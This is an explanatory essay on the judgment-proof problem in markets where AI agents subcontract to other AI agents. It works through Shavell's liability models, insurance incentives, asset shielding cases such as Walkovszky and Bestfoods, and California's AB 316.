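# Judgment-proof and disposable vendors in markets of AI agents

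## Liability as a safeguard when agents hire agents

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one has caused. It discourages careless work in most trades because business owners know they may end up in court. This safeguard is weaker when a business is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay in full the damages a court would award, or disposable, meaning its owner loses little by abandoning it and opening another. AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, may make such businesses more common because one person can run several small firms at once, and firms can hire one another without a human checking who the other party is.

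Suppose a furniture wholesaler tells its AI purchasing agent to hire a bookkeeper. The agent compares offers and signs a contract with a bookkeeping business, whose owner does the work with AI agents of her own. One of those agents cannot read the wholesaler's old ledger files, so it hires a data-migration business, whose agent converts the files and deletes the originals. A week later the bookkeeper opens the converted copies and finds them empty. Rebuilding nine years of records from bank statements and paper invoices costs the wholesaler $100,000.

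The wholesaler is the originating principal because it placed the original order and the work is for its benefit. The other two businesses are vendors, separately owned firms that use AI agents to do work for a fee. The bookkeeping business is the first-tier vendor because it contracts directly with the wholesaler, and the migration business is a sub-vendor. The three businesses form a delegation chain. Nobody at the wholesaler has heard of the migration business, and quite possibly nobody at the bookkeeping business has either.

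### What liability is for

Liability serves two purposes here. One is to compensate the wholesaler by moving the $100,000 bill to whoever ought to bear it. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil describes ordinary damages as money intended to make the plaintiff whole.

Liability also deters carelessness. Suppose a checked backup before each migration costs $500 and cuts the chance of destroying the records from 3 in 100 to 1 in 100 (the figures are invented). The backup is well worth making, because it prevents $2,000 of expected harm, 2 per cent of $100,000. But a vendor that never has to pay for lost records would spend $500 on the backup and gain nothing. If the vendor is liable, skipping the backup leaves it with an expected bill of $3,000.

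Lawyers and economists use the word "care" for money or effort spent to make harm less likely, such as the $500 spent on the backup. With AI agents, it would also cover measures such as limits on what an agent may delete without asking. The careful vendor's expected costs depend on the legal rule. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays, however careful they were, so the careful vendor spends $500 on the backup and still expects to pay $1,000 in damages. Under negligence, a vendor pays only if it took less than due care, so if a court regards a checked backup as due care, the careful vendor spends its $500 and owes nothing more. Making the backup is cheaper than skipping it under both rules.

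The wholesaler could bring its claim in contract or in tort. A contract claim rests on a promise. The bookkeeping business agreed to keep the books and failed to, so it owes the wholesaler for the resulting loss. Normally only the parties to a contract can sue on it, and the wholesaler has no contract with the migration business. A tort claim rests on a duty that the law imposes whether or not anyone has agreed to it, such as the duty not to injure others through carelessness. It therefore suits a victim who never dealt with the person who did the harm. Having a contract is not always an advantage, because it can also limit what a vendor owes, often to the amount of its fees.

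Whichever claim it brings, the wholesaler will probably be suing a company, and under limited liability a company's owners can lose no more than they put into it. If the migration business is a company with $4,000 in the bank and no insurance, a court can award the full $100,000 and the wholesaler will still collect at most $4,000. The owner's house and savings are ordinarily out of reach. Limited liability exists for good reason, since few people would invest in a risky business if they could lose everything they own because of a single accident.

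### Who answers for an AI agent

The wholesaler cannot sue the migration business's agent for deleting the files. The actuary James Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction; they are tools, and the law attributes their actions to their owners. *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, a PYMNTS article, reports a law firm's analysis that software cannot own property or take on obligations, so a court has nothing to collect from it.

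The word "agent" can mislead here because an AI agent does not fit the common-law definition. In the common law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The leading American statement of that law, which Kolt (2026) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*, defines the relationship as one between two persons. Courts can still treat an AI agent's transaction as its user's own. Gamma Law, the law firm in the PYMNTS report, expects them to do so when the agent acted under authority that the user gave it, an approach the firm calls "functional attribution". This is a forecast about American courts, not a settled rule, though Li considers the underlying principle beyond serious dispute.

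In the example, each agent's act counts as the act of the business it works for. The purchasing agent's signature binds the wholesaler, even though nobody there read the contract. The bookkeeping business has hired the migration business, whether or not its owner knows it. The deletion is the migration business's act, as if an employee had done it.

Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling an agent, will work on AI agents that operate at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret. Liability avoids part of this problem because the threat of damages only has to influence the owner rather than the software, and the owner decides whether the agent makes backups and what it may delete. Gamma Law expects courts to examine such choices, including approval requirements, audit logs and emergency shutdowns.

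Vendors of AI tools have already faced lawsuits alongside their clients. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a discrimination case to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. According to Li, the court held that both the employer and Workday could be directly liable for discriminatory hiring decisions, and in May 2025 it certified the case as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the claims are true. The case is decent evidence that using an AI system does not break the link between a vendor and a harm. But Workday is a large company that plaintiffs can easily find and that can afford to pay, so the case is not evidence about small vendors.

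California has since put part of the principle into statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. The section bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Labour unions were among its supporters, and the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

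The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right, because a defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the wholesaler sues in California, the migration business cannot argue that its agent decided on its own to delete the files, but it can argue that the bookkeeping business's agent pointed its agent to the wrong folder, or that a sensible wholesaler would have kept a copy. In a chain of three firms, a defendant can usually blame someone else, so the wholesaler may need to sue more than one firm to recover the whole loss.

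AB 316 does not create a new claim either. The wholesaler still has to show a broken promise, or the lack of "ordinary care or skill" that California's general negligence rule requires. This may be hard to prove. Li mentions an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and notes that it was not straightforward to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Even with perfect logs and no excuse available under AB 316, a vendor with no money cannot pay damages.

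### The case for leaving it to the courts

A sceptic can reply that the wholesaler's problem is common to all outsourcing. A firm that hires a human bookkeeper seldom asks which IT contractor the bookkeeper uses, and builders hire subcontractors whom the homeowner never meets. When one of these strangers does bad work, the customer sues, the stranger or its insurer pays, and other customers hear about it. AI agents make the hiring faster and cheaper, but the law holds deployers responsible for what their agents do, so there is still a liable business at every link in the chain. Special rules for AI vendors would then add cost but little safety, and most of that cost would fall on small, honest newcomers. On this view, supporters of new rules should first show where the existing ones fail.

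The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan defend parts of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They hold that the developers and deployers of AI should bear the primary responsibility for preventing accidents, as those of other technologies do. They expect market forces to give these companies enough reason to prevent accidents in many cases, and want safety regulation to fill the gaps. They also predict that badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using.

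They list liability as one regulatory tool among several, alongside standards, audits, inspections and certification. They think it suits AI better than trying to assess every risk in advance, but they write that it has "important limitations": it can be unclear what caused a harm, and liability may discourage useful technology. They most favour resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, and repeated this in a later guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

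Others rely more heavily on liability. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball describes "liability advocates" who believe that liability is necessary for a "race to the top" in AI safety, and Ball grants that they have a point. Weil wants to go beyond ordinary damages. Because a developer could never pay for an uninsurable catastrophe caused by its system, Weil would have courts hold developers liable for creating such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Weil has the largest imaginable harms in mind, but the same problem arises with much smaller harms when the defendant is small, since a small enough vendor could not pay even $100,000 in damages.

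The best evidence that Kapoor and Narayanan offer for market discipline comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, with a reputation for caution, had the best safety record and pulled ahead. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Kapoor and Narayanan think poor safety caused much of this commercial failure. They may be right, but all three were big, well-known companies that had spent heavily to enter the business and needed a regulator's permission to stay in it, so they had a lot to lose if they were forced out. It is hard to say how much the example applies to a data-migration business set up last month.

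Their account of older industries is more useful because it explains when liability works. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines competed by cutting corners on safety. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these firms could do so because other people bore the costs and customers had trouble telling safe firms from dangerous ones. The race to the bottom stopped once regulation, in which they include liability, made firms bear the costs themselves. A vendor that cannot pay damages does not bear those costs, even if a court holds it liable.

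The sceptic's argument therefore assumes that when the wholesaler comes to collect, the migration business will still exist, the wholesaler will be able to find it and whoever stands behind it, and it will have enough money or insurance to pay. When established firms outsource to each other, the vendor usually meets these conditions, which may be why people seldom state them. Whether vendors meet them in a market where agents hire agents is a factual question that neither the attribution rule nor AB 316 settles.

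### Clients and strangers

If the premise fails, how much that matters depends partly on who is hurt. The wholesaler chose to contract, and it could have told its purchasing agent to demand proof of insurance, hold back part of the fee until the books were in order, or keep a copy of the ledgers. If it knew that a vendor could never pay for a mistake, it could insist on a lower price or go elsewhere. When a client like this bears the loss, one can fairly argue that it took a risk it could have managed. That argument is weaker for the migration business, which the wholesaler did not choose and could not inspect.

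People who have no contract with the vendor are in a worse position. Suppose the migration agent empties the ledgers and also exposes the wholesaler's payroll file, which a thief uses to steal from the bank accounts of a dozen warehouse workers. The workers did not hire the vendor, so they had no chance to negotiate a price or ask about insurance, and any suit they bring against the migration business would have to be in tort.

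A client has a reason to pay a bit more for a careful vendor that can cover its debts when the vendor's mistakes would harm the client itself. If the mistakes would harm strangers instead, a vendor with no assets or insurance can charge less, and the client keeps part of the saving. Neither side then has a financial reason to want a vendor that can compensate those strangers, unless a court holds the client liable for the vendor's mistakes.

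## How limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

The migration business has $4,000 and no insurance, so it could pay only a small part of the $100,000 it would owe for destroying the wholesaler's records. Its expected bill is $120 (3 per cent of $4,000) if it skips the $500 backup and $40 (1 per cent) if it makes one. An owner who considers only money will not spend $500 to save $80. Under strict liability, the backup begins to pay for itself once the business has more than $25,000 to lose, since 2 per cent of $25,000 is $500.

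Economists call this effect of limited assets the judgment-proof problem. *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers 1983) analysed part of it in a model without insurance. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analysed more of it, including insurance and the decision whether to do risky work at all, and most later papers start from its model.

### Shavell's model

A vendor that might cause an accident chooses a level of care x, measured in dollars. Care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes a fixed loss L. The vendor's assets, y, are smaller than L, so it can pay at most y. The victim can do nothing to prevent the accident. This assumption fits the warehouse workers better than the wholesaler, which could have kept a copy of its ledgers.

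Somebody has to bear both the cost of care and the expected loss, so the efficient level of care is the one that minimises their sum:

x + p(x)L

Under strict liability the vendor pays for its care and, after an accident, hands over everything it has. If its owner is risk neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average result in dollars, the vendor minimises a smaller sum:

x + p(x)y

The two expressions differ only in that the vendor's assets, y, have replaced the loss, L. Shavell proves that a vendor with assets below some threshold takes no care, and that above the threshold care rises with assets. A risk-neutral vendor reaches the efficient level only when its assets cover the whole loss. Higher damages do not help, because a vendor that cannot pay $100,000 cannot pay $200,000 either.

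### A worked example

In the backup example the vendor had a single precaution to accept or refuse. Suppose instead that it can buy as much or as little care as it likes, that L is $100,000, and that

p(x) = 0.1e^(-x/1000)

A vendor that takes no care then has a 10 per cent chance of an accident, and every $693 it spends halves the remaining risk. (The formula is invented and chosen for easy arithmetic.)

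Care is at the efficient level when the last dollar spent on it reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. If x dollars are spent on care, the expected loss is 10,000e^(-x/1000) dollars, so an extra dollar of care reduces it by 10e^(-x/1000) dollars. That reduction equals one dollar when x is 1,000 times the natural logarithm of 10, or $2,303. The risk is then 1 per cent, the expected loss is $1,000, and care and expected loss total $3,303.

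For a vendor with assets y, an extra dollar of care saves only (y/10,000)e^(-x/1000) dollars. Setting this equal to one dollar gives

x = 1,000 × ln(y/10,000)

A vendor with $30,000 in assets spends 1,000 × ln 3, or $1,099, on care, which lowers the risk to 3.3 per cent. A vendor with $10,000 or less spends nothing, because even the first dollar of care would save it no more than a dollar, so the risk stays at 10 per cent. This includes the migration business, which has $4,000.

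The vendor with $30,000 in assets spends $1,204 less on care than it should, which raises the expected loss by $2,333, to $3,333. The vendor expects to pay $1,000 of that loss (3.3 per cent of $30,000), and the victim bears the other $2,333.

### Why negligence works better

Shavell assumes that under a negligence rule, courts set due care at the efficient level, which is $2,303 in the example. The vendor can spend that much and avoid liability, or spend less and risk its assets. If it spends less, it faces the same trade-off as under strict liability and takes the same care.

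A negligent vendor with $30,000 spends $1,099 on care and expects to pay $1,000 in damages. The total of $2,099 is less than the $2,303 cost of full care, so the vendor stays negligent. More generally, a vendor with assets y of at least $10,000 expects to pay $1,000 in damages at its best negligent choice, so its total cost is 1,000 × ln(y/10,000) + 1,000. This reaches $2,303 when y is $100,000/e, or about $36,800. Vendors with more than that take full care, even if they could pay only a little more than a third of the loss. At the threshold, spending on care jumps from $1,303 to $2,303.

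| Vendor's assets | Care under strict liability | Accident risk | Care under negligence | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $0 | 10% | $0 | 10% |
| $10,000 | $0 | 10% | $0 | 10% |
| $30,000 | $1,099 | 3.3% | $1,099 | 3.3% |
| $50,000 | $1,609 | 2% | $2,303 | 1% |
| $100,000 | $2,303 | 1% | $2,303 | 1% |

Negligence gives vendors with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because the last dollar spent on reaching due care removes their liability altogether. Under strict liability, that dollar only makes a payment slightly less likely. Summers had already analysed this point. The advantage depends on a court being able to tell what care the vendor took, which can be hard when nobody can reconstruct what an agent did. Vendors with the fewest assets spend nothing on care under either rule.

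### Taking on too much risky work

Limited assets can also lead a vendor to take jobs it should refuse. A job is worth taking only if its value exceeds the cost of care plus the expected loss, but a risk-neutral vendor under strict liability counts only the cost of care and its own expected payment. The vendor with $30,000 will accept a job that brings in $2,500 before these costs, because it expects them to total $2,099. At the level of care it takes, the cost of care plus the full expected loss is $4,432. A vendor with $4,000 will accept any job that brings in more than $400, although the expected loss is $10,000.

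Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In a market of small vendors, limited assets also affect prices. A solvent vendor under strict liability must charge at least $3,303 to cover its care and its liability, and the vendor with $4,000 in assets can undercut it by $2,903. A well-informed client would add to the cheaper vendor's price the $9,600 of expected loss that it could not recover. But if the loss would fall on strangers, or if the client does not know how little the vendor has, the client is likely to choose the cheaper vendor.

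A negligence rule does not solve this problem, because a vendor that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Even a solvent vendor therefore counts only $2,303 of the true $3,303 cost. Shavell notes that a lack of assets makes this tendency worse.

### Why poor vendors decline insurance

Shavell shows that a vendor with few assets wants insurance less than a rich one does. In his example, if a vendor with $30,000 in assets buys full cover against a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of its premium pays for the $70,000 that it could never have paid itself. That part of the premium benefits the victim but not the vendor.

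Suppose an insurer can observe the vendor's care and charges a premium equal to expected claims. A fully insured vendor minimizes its costs by taking efficient care, so it spends $2,303 on care and $1,000 on the premium, a total of $3,303. Without insurance, it expects to spend $2,099. A risk-neutral owner therefore saves $1,204 on average by staying uninsured. Shavell finds that risk-neutral owners never buy cover when their assets are less than the loss.

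Owners who dislike risk sometimes buy liability insurance. Under strict liability, owners with assets below a critical level buy none. Those above it buy full cover and take efficient care, provided that the insurer can observe care. For example, if there is a 1 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of harm and an owner's satisfaction grows with the square root of her wealth, she buys full cover only if she has more than about $50,250 in assets. If the insurer cannot observe care, the critical level is higher, and those who do insure buy only partial cover, because a fully insured vendor would have no financial reason to be careful.

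Under negligence, no vendor in the model buys insurance, because taking due care is a cheaper way to avoid paying damages. Vendors might still want insurance if they are unsure what a court will regard as due care. Voluntary insurance is therefore least likely among the vendors whose victims most need it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) examines making insurance compulsory.

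### When care costs money

Shavell treats care as effort, such as driving attentively, which has a cost but leaves the injurer's bank balance alone. A footnote calls the effect of dropping this assumption unimportant. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that it can reverse the result. If an accident would bankrupt the vendor, any money it has already spent on safety is money that the victim can no longer collect. The vendor therefore minimises

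x + p(x)(y − x)

In *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain that when a vendor cannot cover the full loss, a dollar of care costs it only 1 − p(x), because it would have lost that dollar anyway with probability p(x). The victim pays the rest through lower compensation. Under strict liability, this discount can push care above the efficient level when the vendor's assets nearly cover the loss. Care falls back to the efficient level once the vendor can pay in full.

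In the worked example the effect is tiny. In a numerical solution of Beard's version, the vendor with $30,000 spends $1,095 instead of $1,099. Its discount is only about 3.3 cents on the dollar, and spending also leaves it with slightly less to lose, which offsets the discount. Vendors with between about $101,300 and $102,300 do take too much care, but they overspend by at most $10. The level of assets below which a vendor spends nothing falls from $10,000 to $9,000, and the negligence threshold rises from about $36,800 to $38,100. The discount would matter more in work that often goes wrong even when the vendor takes care.

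Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, describe Beard's version as a one-pocket model, in which the injurer pays for care and damages from the same funds. Shavell's is a two-pocket model, in which only the funds for damages are limited. They add that a two-pocket model also fits an injurer whose liability is capped by statute, because spending on care does not lower the cap. The same reasoning applies to a contractual cap. In the worked example, a rich vendor whose contract limits its liability to $10,000 in fees has no more financial reason to take care than a vendor that owns only $10,000.

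A vendor may take care by paying for model runs that check an agent's output, a test environment and an outside reviewer. It spends this money before any accident, which leaves less to pay damages. Beard's version of the formula is the right one for such a vendor, but at the risks assumed here its answers differ from those of Shavell's simpler formula by a few dollars, so Shavell's is a good approximation.

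Unlike money spent on tests, the unpaid evenings an owner spends reading logs do not reduce what the company could pay in damages. In *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care*, Friehe and Tabbach study injurers who choose both paid and unpaid care, and find that paid care may exceed the efficient level under both strict liability and negligence. An owner close to insolvency has some reason to buy more automated tests and read fewer logs herself, since her creditors bear part of the cost of the tests.

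The case for negligence may also be weaker when care costs money. MacMinn (2002) finds in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that injurers then take more care under strict liability than under negligence, whether they are companies or risk-averse individuals. Miceli and Segerson reach the opposite conclusion, that negligence produces efficient care over a wider range of assets, but the two papers use different negligence rules. Friehe (2007) points out in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* that MacMinn's injurers pay only for harm that their negligence caused, and not for accidents that would have happened even with due care.

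That difference changes the result in the worked example. Under MacMinn's kind of rule, a careless vendor does not pay for the 1 per cent of cases in which a careful one would also have failed. Carelessness therefore costs the vendor less, and the jump to full care at $36,800 disappears. With paid care, the vendor with $30,000 spends about $1,086, slightly less than the $1,095 it would spend under strict liability. Defendants in real cases can argue that care would not have prevented the loss, and California's AB 316 leaves this argument open to AI vendors. The $36,800 threshold is therefore best read as the result when a court holds a careless vendor liable for the whole loss without considering that argument.

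Legal costs can further weaken the incentive to take care under either rule. Miceli and Segerson assume that a vendor pays its own lawyers before the victim collects anything. If a lawsuit costs each side $15,000, nobody gains by suing a vendor with $30,000, so the vendor can spend nothing on care without risking a lawsuit. A vendor with $31,000 would spend $1,000 on care, because that would reduce its assets to $30,000 and make it not worth suing.

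### Precautions that make accidents smaller

Many precautions with AI agents, such as spending limits, narrow permissions and tools for undoing an agent's actions, reduce the harm from an accident rather than its likelihood. Suppose the migration agent converts three years of ledgers at a time and stops for a check before continuing. A failure would then cost the wholesaler about $33,000 instead of $100,000. A vendor with $30,000 would lose everything either way, so it has no financial reason to work in batches.

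Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest prove that if an accident would bankrupt an injurer, the injurer has some reason to prevent accidents but none to limit their size, whether or not the care costs money. In their example, an injurer has assets of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of an accident. If the harm grows from 120 to 240, the expected loss doubles from 12 to 24, but the injurer's expected payment stays at 10. If the risk doubles instead, the expected payment rises from 10 to 20.

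Richer vendors do have a reason to work in batches. If the conversion failed, a vendor with $60,000 would save about $27,000 by having done so, so at a 3 per cent risk of failure it would pay up to $800 for the precaution. But the two economists also find that an injurer who could afford to pay may do better by dropping all care that limits harm and spending more on prevention, since a large accident then costs it no more than its assets. An AI vendor doing this would run many tests before launch and put few limits on what the agent can do afterwards.

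*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* (Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, 2022) provides some experimental support. In its laboratory test, two firms could invest to reduce a harm they caused jointly, and limited solvency led to underinvestment. This is evidence that the incentive affects real people. But a laboratory cannot reproduce an owner's pride in her work or her fear of losing a regular client, either of which could make a vendor with few assets more careful than the model predicts.

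### Owners who dislike risk

The owner of a small business may well be risk averse, and Friehe shows that under strict liability a risk-averse injurer can take less care than a somewhat poorer one. Care rises with wealth among injurers who could not pay damages in full, because the richer ones have more to lose in an accident. Once an injurer can pay in full, further wealth leaves the loss unchanged but makes it hurt less, so she may take less care.

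In Friehe's numerical example, the harm is 10 units. Injurers with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than those with 15.6 or more, even though care requires only effort. When care costs money, the level of care also drops by about 5.5 per cent at the point where injurers become able to pay for the harm. The result depends on how risk aversion changes with wealth and on how likely the accident is.

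None of this helps much when a vendor has few assets. The careful injurers in Friehe's model have assets worth at least nine-tenths of the harm. When assets are less than the harm, care still falls as assets fall, and the poorest injurers still take none. The model also concerns a person whose own wealth is at stake, whereas an owner who keeps only a small part of her savings in a company has less reason to worry about losing that part.

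### Assets that the owner can choose

Courts could respond by setting a lower standard of care for poor vendors. *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2004) shows that this can lead them to take more care. In the worked example, the vendor with $30,000 refuses to spend $2,303 on care but would meet any standard that costs up to $2,099. Lowering the standard from $2,303 to $2,099 would therefore cut the risk from 3.3 per cent to 1.2 per cent. The highest standard the migration business would meet costs $400, which would still leave a risk of 6.7 per cent.

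Ganuza and Gomez concede that their rule fails when injurers can manipulate their assets, because it would then reward them for doing risky work with fewer assets, for example by outsourcing it or using subsidiaries with too little capital. They think the rule is best suited to everyday activities such as cycling and gardening, where people do not arrange their wealth around possible lawsuits.

Ordinary liability already gives an owner a financial reason to keep a vendor's assets low. If the owner of the vendor with $30,000 moves $20,000 out of a claimant's reach before an accident, the vendor's spending on care falls from $1,099 to nothing and the accident risk triples to 10 per cent. The vendor's expected costs fall by about $1,100, so the owner gains if moving the money costs less than that.

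## How owners keep assets out of a claimant's reach

The migration business may have only $4,000 because its owner has no more to put in, or because she keeps the rest of her money elsewhere. Limited liability lets her largely decide in advance how much a future claimant will get. She can divide her business into many small companies, borrow against its assets so that a lender collects before any accident victim, or hire someone else's small firm to do the risky work. These steps are usually lawful if she takes them before anyone has a claim.

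### Dividing a business into many companies

Suppose an owner has $100,000 and is serving ten clients, and each job carries the same risks as in the earlier worked example. If she keeps everything in one company, under strict liability she has reason to spend about $2,303 on care for each job, and her expected damages are about $1,000 per job. (This ignores the small chance that two jobs fail at once.) If she sets up ten companies, each with $10,000 and one client, she has no reason to spend anything on care. Each company then has a 10 per cent chance of losing its $10,000, so her expected damages are still about $1,000 per job. She saves about $23,000 on care, less the cost of running nine extra companies. The expected harm from each job rises from $1,000 to $10,000, of which her companies pay a tenth.

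Taxi owners in New York did this for decades. The best-known example is the New York Court of Appeals' *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). A cab owned by the Seon Cab Corporation ran down John Walkovszky and severely injured him. Seon was one of ten companies in which William Carlton allegedly held shares. Each company had two cabs and, it seems, only the $10,000 of insurance per cab that the law required. According to the complaint, the ten companies shared their financing, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. *Corporations—Stockholders' Personal Liability*, a case note on the decision, adds that both of Seon's cabs were heavily mortgaged, so Walkovszky could not expect much from their sale either.

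Carlton's fleet was small by local standards. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), an earlier case in a New York trial court, a cab had fractured a woman's pelvis. Judge Saul Street learned that one family ran 300 cabs through 150 companies with identical officers. The family's claims staff refused to offer her more than $3,500 because the company that owned the cab had only a $5,000 bond and two cabs worth $2,300 each. The family's other 298 cabs, worth about $685,000 at that price, belonged to sister companies.

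Street also reported that 380 companies owned the city's 8,424 fleet cabs in 1937, an average of 22 each, and that 2,120 companies owned 6,816 cabs by 1958, or about three each. Some owners may have wanted to save tax, since companies then paid 30 per cent on their first $25,000 of income and 52 per cent on the rest. Street thought most of them mainly wanted to avoid paying accident victims. The counts are not enough to separate the two motives, but the claims staff's answer in *Teller* shows that owners knew how to use the split between companies once someone sued.

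### Borrowing so that lenders come first

An owner can also protect an asset by pledging it to a lender. If the company fails, the lender is repaid from that asset first, and accident victims collect from what remains. Che and Spier (2005) use a small example in *Strategic Judgment Proofing* to show that pledging assets can make an owner either more or less careful.

An owner needs $300 to buy a taxi licence, which keeps its value and will bring in $200 in cash. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. The chance of one is 20 per cent, or 10 per cent if she takes care, which is as bad for her as losing $18. If she borrows exactly $300 secured on the licence, the lender takes no risk and so, in this example, charges no interest. An accident would cost her the $200 in cash, so she takes care because the lower risk is worth $20 to her, more than the $18.

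If the law put victims ahead of the lender, the lender would demand about $333 in repayment to cover the risk of losing its money. The owner would then have only $167 at stake, so the lower risk would be worth $16.70 to her, and she would not make the effort. Secured borrowing up to the price of the licence therefore makes her more careful. But she can also borrow against the $200 that the business has yet to earn and take that money out at once, after which an accident costs her nothing.

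| What she borrows | Who collects first | What an accident costs her | What the victim can collect | Does she take care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | Lender | $200 | $200 | Yes |
| $300 | Victim | $167 | $500 | No |
| $500 | Lender | $0 | $0 | No |

Borrowing $500 leaves her with $200 for certain. Borrowing $300 and taking care leaves her with $162 on average, which is 90 per cent of $200 less the $18 of effort. She gains from the larger loan unless taking the extra money out of the company costs her more than $38. She has to take it out, for example as salary or dividends, because a claimant can still reach cash that stays in the company.

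Che and Spier prove that even a company that could have paid every claim may borrow so much that it no longer can. A lender that monitors the company closely does not prevent this, because the lender and the owner can share what the victim loses. They propose paying lenders before victims only up to the amount the business needed to borrow, which is $300 here. Any further loan would rank behind the victims and not protect the owner.

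Real taxi owners in New York behaved much like the one in the example. Che and Spier cite *New York Times* reporting from the 1990s, when a licence was worth about $275,000 and owners often borrowed so heavily against it that accident victims could collect little. Thomas Armstrong, a blind pencil seller, collected $10,000 of a million-dollar award. Owners had taken on much of the debt before the accidents, but some illegally borrowed more after a court had found them liable. Taxi and livery accidents in the city rose by 41 per cent in that decade, though this does not show that the borrowing caused the rise.

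A firm like the migration business has no licence to pledge and may never need a loan. Its owner can get much the same result by paying herself the fees every week. She can also keep her software and equipment in a second company that rents them to the first. Che and Spier say their model covers this arrangement too.

### Leaving the risky work to small firms

An established company can pay a small firm to do its dangerous work. If the small firm cannot pay for the harm it causes, the two can share what they save. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, models such a bargain and finds that the hired party takes less care as its share of the penalty grows, because it may be unable to pay that share.

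In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this pattern in American industry. They focused on workplace hazards that cause disease many years later, when damages may be very large and a small employer may no longer exist, and ran a regression on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980. According to Che and Spier, the number of small corporations rose by 20 per cent, which Ringleb and Wiggins attributed to large companies closing risky operations and buying from small firms instead. In a book chapter, Ringleb and Wiggins link the timing to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s.

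The finding is suggestive, but people start small firms for many reasons, and a count of new firms does not show who sent them work. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Che and Spier cite a 2002 study by Brooks, which found that oil companies took more work in-house after their liability for spills increased, perhaps because they needed closer control over safety. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of accidental pollution under US states' differing liability laws, finds that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but did not necessarily become more numerous. It also finds that, once the analysis accounts for the possibility that pollution affects which laws states adopt, strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, even though small firms were partly sheltered from liability.

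Data migration also differs from the hazards Ringleb and Wiggins had in mind. The wholesaler's bookkeeper found the empty files within a week, so the migration business could not count on years of delay, and its protection comes instead from having little money.

### What companies did after *Bestfoods*

Better evidence comes from a legal change that affected some companies and not others. The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, at an average cost of about $43 million for sites on its priority list. If a subsidiary could not pay, courts in some parts of the country held its parent company liable if the parent had controlled the subsidiary, or even just had the power to. Courts elsewhere required veil piercing, in which a court makes owners pay a company's debts despite limited liability. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998),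 the US Supreme Court rejected the broader tests, so a parent now pays only if a court pierces the veil or if the parent itself operated the polluting facility.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this ruling as a natural experiment, comparing plants in regions where it gave parents new protection with plants in regions that had already required veil piercing. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, and their main estimates compare plants with the same parent and emissions of the same chemical. In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 per cent at plants whose parents gained protection, relative to the other plants. At plants with publicly traded parents, it rose by about 17 per cent. Plants without a parent company showed no such change, which makes it less likely that some other regional event caused the increase.

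The plants polluted more because they cut back on cleaner equipment and processes by 15 to 17 per cent, while production and employment barely changed. The increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries. This is consistent with parents responding to the shield, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. Investors also seem to have valued the protection, since shares in the parents with the most affected plants gained about 1 per cent relative to those of other parents around the oral arguments.

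This is strong evidence that real owners take less care when the law shields them better. The effect is much smaller than in the worked example, where care fell to nothing. But *Bestfoods* removed only part of the parent companies' exposure to liability, and other environmental rules still applied to operating plants. Small data-service vendors seldom face comparable inspections, so a similar shield might change their behaviour more.

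Large corporate groups also seem to choose which subsidiaries carry their risks. Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal studied 7,400 sites belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* (2024). The dirtiest sites were mostly several layers of ownership below the parent, and each extra layer was associated with 39 per cent more toxic emissions. Parents based in states with strict environmental rules kept their polluting sites at a greater distance. Lee and Bansal see this as a buffer against legal risk, and the correlation is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

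### Why most large companies hold back

*The Death of Liability* (LoPucki, 1996) predicted that every large company would use these methods. LoPucki compared liability to a poker game in which players can win without putting any chips in the pot. Large companies had not shielded their assets because insurance was cheap, their reputations mattered and shielding required a lot of record-keeping. Computers were making the records cheaper, and LoPucki expected each company that shielded its assets to put pressure on its competitors to do the same.

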